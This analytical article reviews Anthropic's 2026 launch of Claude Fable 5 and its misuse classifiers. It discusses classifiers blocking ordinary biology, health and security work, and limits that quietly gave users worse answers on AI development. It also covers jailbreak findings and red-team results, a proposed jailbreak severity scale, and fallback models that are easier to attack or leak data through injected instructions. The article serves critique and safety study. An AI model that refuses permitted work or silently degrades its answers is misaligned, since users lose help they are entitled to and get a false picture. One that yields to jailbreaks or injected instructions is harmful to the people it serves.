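Anthropic disclosed in its launch announcement that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak during brief initial testing. Other outside teams had found no universal jailbreak on long agent tasks. The Institute has often eventually broken the systems it tested, so its partial success was a better guide to what a skilled and patient attacker could do than the bounty's null result.

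Anthropic said that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make jailbreaks take enough time and effort that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale. The release therefore depended not only on the classifiers but also on monitoring, quick repairs, and Anthropic noticing jailbreaks that their finders kept secret.

### Who paid for the safety margin

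Fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. For people outside the restricted subjects, Fable 5 performed essentially as well as Mythos 5. But the average doesn't show how unevenly fallbacks were distributed among users. If 4% of sessions concerned biology and the filters diverted all of them, the average could still be under 5%, even though a biology student would almost never get an answer from Fable 5.

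Anthropic knowingly launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The blocked queries included everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology. The alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while researchers refined the filter.

Security workers had similar trouble. An account of one person's early testing on longform.social suggested that the classifiers might be flagging anything related to cybersecurity, without distinguishing attackers from defenders. Developers complained too. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

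The great majority of these diversions were probably mistakes, in that the user meant no harm, as is usual when misuse is rare. They are easier to defend because the user still gets an answer from a strong model, though that is little help to a researcher who needs the stronger model.

### Limits that users couldn't see

Anthropic told users about fallbacks in hacking, biology and chemistry, but Fable 5 launched with hidden limits on how much it would help people develop AI. Anthropic reversed this policy within days.

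One argument for hiding a guardrail is security. If a block is visible, an attacker can see which wording failed, adjust it and try again. Attackers can't probe a limit they don't notice, and someone who doesn't know a better answer exists may not look for it elsewhere.

But honest users are deceived in the same way. An engineer who gets a weak answer may conclude that an idea is bad or that the problem is beyond current models, when the developer has withheld help. Researchers who test the model would publish wrong results about its abilities. Users also can't report a false positive they don't know about, so the developer loses one of its main ways to find and correct mistakes.

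Such limits are especially awkward when they apply to AI development. A developer may have good safety reasons to restrict help with building more powerful models, but the restriction also hampers its competitors. Customers and regulators can judge which purpose the restriction serves if it is public; otherwise they have to trust the company that benefits from it.

A developer can get much of the security benefit without deceiving anyone. It can tell users that a restriction applied while keeping secret which features of the request triggered it. It can also hide its monitoring, which doesn't change the answers users receive. Quietly giving worse answers is hard to justify in an area as broad as AI development, where most of the people affected are doing ordinary work.

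Even announced fallbacks caused confusion. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a post on a software developer's blog, paddo (2026) recalls that many users were convinced in July that Fable 5 had become less capable. An outside benchmark group found that the model was unchanged and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

### The export controls

Three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

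The government acted after it learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* explains why this could alarm officials. Anthropic had decided that the unfiltered model was too great a hacking risk to release publicly. If the filters were easy to jailbreak, Fable 5 would pose a similar risk. Governments intervene over risks of that size in other technologies.

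Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed no unusual abilities. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. In Anthropic's view, the researchers had entered the filters' safety margin and obtained routine defensive work, but had not reached the abilities the filters were meant to restrict.

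This is a strong answer about the particular flaws in the report, but a less conclusive one about the technique, since a method that produces an easy result on the first attempt might produce a harder one after more work. Anthropic says its review found no abilities unique to the Mythos models, and that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. But the government had to act on a report of a breach before two weeks of joint testing had shown how far the breach went.

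Export controls were still a clumsy remedy. If the filters had failed, an American criminal could have misused Fable 5 as easily as a foreign one. The order also cut off the defenders who were using Mythos 5 to repair critical software. Some US organisations regained access after two weeks, but the government and Anthropic were still discussing access for the wider group of domestic and foreign partners when the controls ended.

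Before Fable 5 came back, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, so programmers were interrupted more often. If Anthropic was right that the technique yielded only low-risk work, the classifier added little direct protection, but it did give the government evidence that Anthropic could fix a reported weakness within weeks.

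### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate how serious the Amazon finding was, so Anthropic drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

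- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score is for expert-level output, or help that greatly speeds up experts, where misuse would have severe consequences.
- *Breadth* is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
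- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. One that is already public gets full marks.

If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. Otherwise the assessors add up the four scores to get a provisional level. They can raise it, for instance if no fix is available soon, but they can't lower it.

The capability gain attributed to a jailbreak can depend entirely on the baseline chosen. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to discover the flaw that month, when no other tool could find it, the capability gain would have been real and the jailbreak serious. If a jailbroken model found the same flaw today, the gain would be zero, because every security scanner already detects it.

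By this reasoning, the Amazon finding would probably score at or near zero for capability gain, since much weaker models could reproduce it. The scale is sensible for deciding whether engineers need to respond to a jailbreak immediately, but it would be less suitable for deciding whether a model is safe to release, because the same jailbreak will score lower each time another company releases a stronger model. The companies' written release rules instead measure uplift against a world without today's AI.

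Adding up the four axes can also understate a risk. A technique that gives expert-level help but is secret and hard to use loses points on the last two axes, though neither secrecy nor difficulty would matter to a well-funded intelligence service that already has it. Assessors can raise a score when the rubric makes it too low, so the result depends a good deal on who they are. If the developer does the scoring, it will be judging the seriousness of its own failures. Anthropic has invited outside criticism of the draft.

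Anthropic promised to begin deploying preliminary fixes immediately once it confirmed a jailbreak in the scale's most severe class, and to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. It also promised government testers earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, following the executive order of June 2.

### Narrowing the filters

Anthropic began to shrink the safety margin once Fable 5 was back on sale. In August it rewrote the biology classifier's constitution, the written list of what to block and allow, and consulted experts on which harmless uses to exempt. After the classifier was retrained, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, and most everyday health and school questions reached Fable 5. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic conceded that this meant Fable 5 was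 not yet usable for professional biology research.

A filter may never be able to distinguish some of that work from harmful work by its wording. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated parts of a snake venom that cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Allowing all work on such toxins would help some poisoners, but a filter that blocked it all would also have blocked the development of captopril.

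Fable 5.1 followed in September. Anthropic reported 60% fewer false positives in hacking and let the public use the model to search source code for vulnerabilities. Requests for exploits, penetration testing and the analysis of compiled programs still went to Opus 4.8. Fable 5.2 came out in November. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that early tests showed about 55% fewer blocks than with 5.1. Hacking blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%.

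The two reductions in hacking-related interruptions aren't quite comparable, because the first figure counts false positives and the second counts all blocks. If they measured the same thing, of every 100 interruptions under Fable 5, about 40 would remain under 5.1 and 16 under 5.2.

A filter can block less because it has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, because its threshold has moved, or because its owner has decided to permit more. Only the first involves no loss of safety. Anthropic's rewriting and retraining suggest that the filter did improve, and the company says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as those of 5.1. But Anthropic also changed its policy to permit searching for vulnerabilities. That was reasonable, given how many flaws other available models could already find, yet it means that a drop in blocks doesn't by itself show that the filter is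 more accurate.

The filters still measurably reduced performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 long technical tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. They are the same model, and Anthropic attributed the gap to tasks on which its earlier, less precise hacking safeguards had intervened. As paddo points out, the tasks concern subjects such as physics simulation, formal proofs and graphics processors, and none is about hacking. The gap amounts to three or four tasks, and since each score has a standard error of about two points, it could be somewhat larger or smaller in another run.

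### When the fallback is the weaker model

An older model used as a fallback for suspicious requests is less able to do harm, but it may also be easier to attack. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic for the first time ran its attack tests on agents with the production fallbacks switched on, so the results describe what customers use.

In one coding test by the security company Gray Swan, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 answered the other 369 itself, and no attack on those succeeded. In a test with a stronger attacker, the system sent 64% of requests to the fallback model. Every successful attack was on that model, and none succeeded in the 2,826 cases where Fable 5.1 answered. But in tests where the model operated a computer, only 21 of the 29 successful attacks were on a fallback model.

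Part of the difference arises because the classifiers divert the requests that look most dangerous, leaving Fable 5.1 with the easier ones. But Anthropic also found that the product with its fallbacks was slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the fallback models answered some diverted requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused.

Whether that matters depends on the danger. If someone wants a sophisticated exploit, a weaker model may be unable to write one, so falling back can prevent the harm. If an outsider has hidden an instruction in a web page to make an agent leak a password, the model needs little skill to comply, and the user needs the model that best resists such instructions. In that case, stopping and asking the user would be safer than falling back.

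Trajectory Labs, which compared coding agents for Anthropic, also made 6,500 requests over 74 hours trying to get a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, without success. It obtained four working exploits in tests that also involved another model, so measuring each model separately can understate what an attacker could build by using several together.

### Who gets Mythos

Mythos is the same model with fewer restrictions, for users whom Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic first gave this trusted access to the Glasswing partners, then added a Life Sciences Verification Program and widened its Cyber Verification Program. By November, organisations doing beneficial security or biomedical research could apply for Mythos 5.2 through either program, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

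Vetting gives Anthropic evidence about who is asking and with what authority, which the classifiers lack. But it is slow and favours large institutions that can prove what they do. The biology programme at first admitted only US organisations. A volunteer who maintains widely used free software may need Mythos as much as a bank's security team does, but find it harder to qualify. Vetting also offers no protection if a criminal takes over an approved account or an approved user turns malicious. Anthropic then has only the model's training, any filters still in place and its logs.

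As a compromise, Anthropic's code scanner, Claude Security, lets enterprise customers have Mythos 5.2 inspect their code without joining the verification programme. They get the model's findings but can't prompt it themselves, as paddo noted of the earlier version. A product that performs one defensive task removes much of the need to judge each request, and could spread the benefits of a restricted model more widely than vetting alone.

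The abilities that Anthropic restricts have kept growing. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic tested its models on 1,829 publicly known software flaws. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3%. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled its predecessor's results in searches for flaws in the Firefox browser.

The results in biology were more mixed. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which teams worked on difficult research problems with the model's help. Of the 16 participants given a problem about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. This unreliability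 limited the harm the model could help with, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the policy's second biology threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but wanted to know what result would have changed the company's mind.

### The pause of November 2026

On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches. Anthropic did so because it had found its misuse classifiers "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

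News reports often conflated the release pause with a separate decision that Amodei announced the same day. Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no specific incident prompted the training delay. The release pause has no fixed length and lasts until the classifiers improve.

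In June, Anthropic faced a similar choice and released Fable 5 with a larger safety margin. A larger margin helps when the filter has trouble telling harmless requests from harmful ones, because the company can block both, although this also blocks legitimate users such as biologists. It helps less when attackers can get through the whole filter, and the harm from such a failure grows with the model's abilities. That may be why Anthropic chose to wait this time. Waiting has not hurt the company much in the short run. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that its shares rose about 7% when the market opened.

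Most of the criticism concerns Anthropic's wider strategy, and some of it came before the announcement. Earlier in November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory, and more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters against using AI to build more capable AI. Amodei argues that a careful company at the front of the field leads others to adopt better practices. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic's own standard is "woefully inadequate", so the benefit is not worth drawing rivals into the same race.

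Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the plans a step in the right direction that doesn't go far enough. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that the six-week training delay would set back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues. That estimate doesn't cover the release pause, but a similar objection applies. Holding a model back from the public protects against misuse by customers, but not against risks from the company's own use of it. However, Anthropic separately limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

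Anthropic alone decided that its filters were good enough in June and not good enough in November. Amodei now wants the government to have the power to block releases that pose an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland agrees that the government should have this power but doubts that any procedure can avoid disputed judgements while the science of measuring these risks is so immature.
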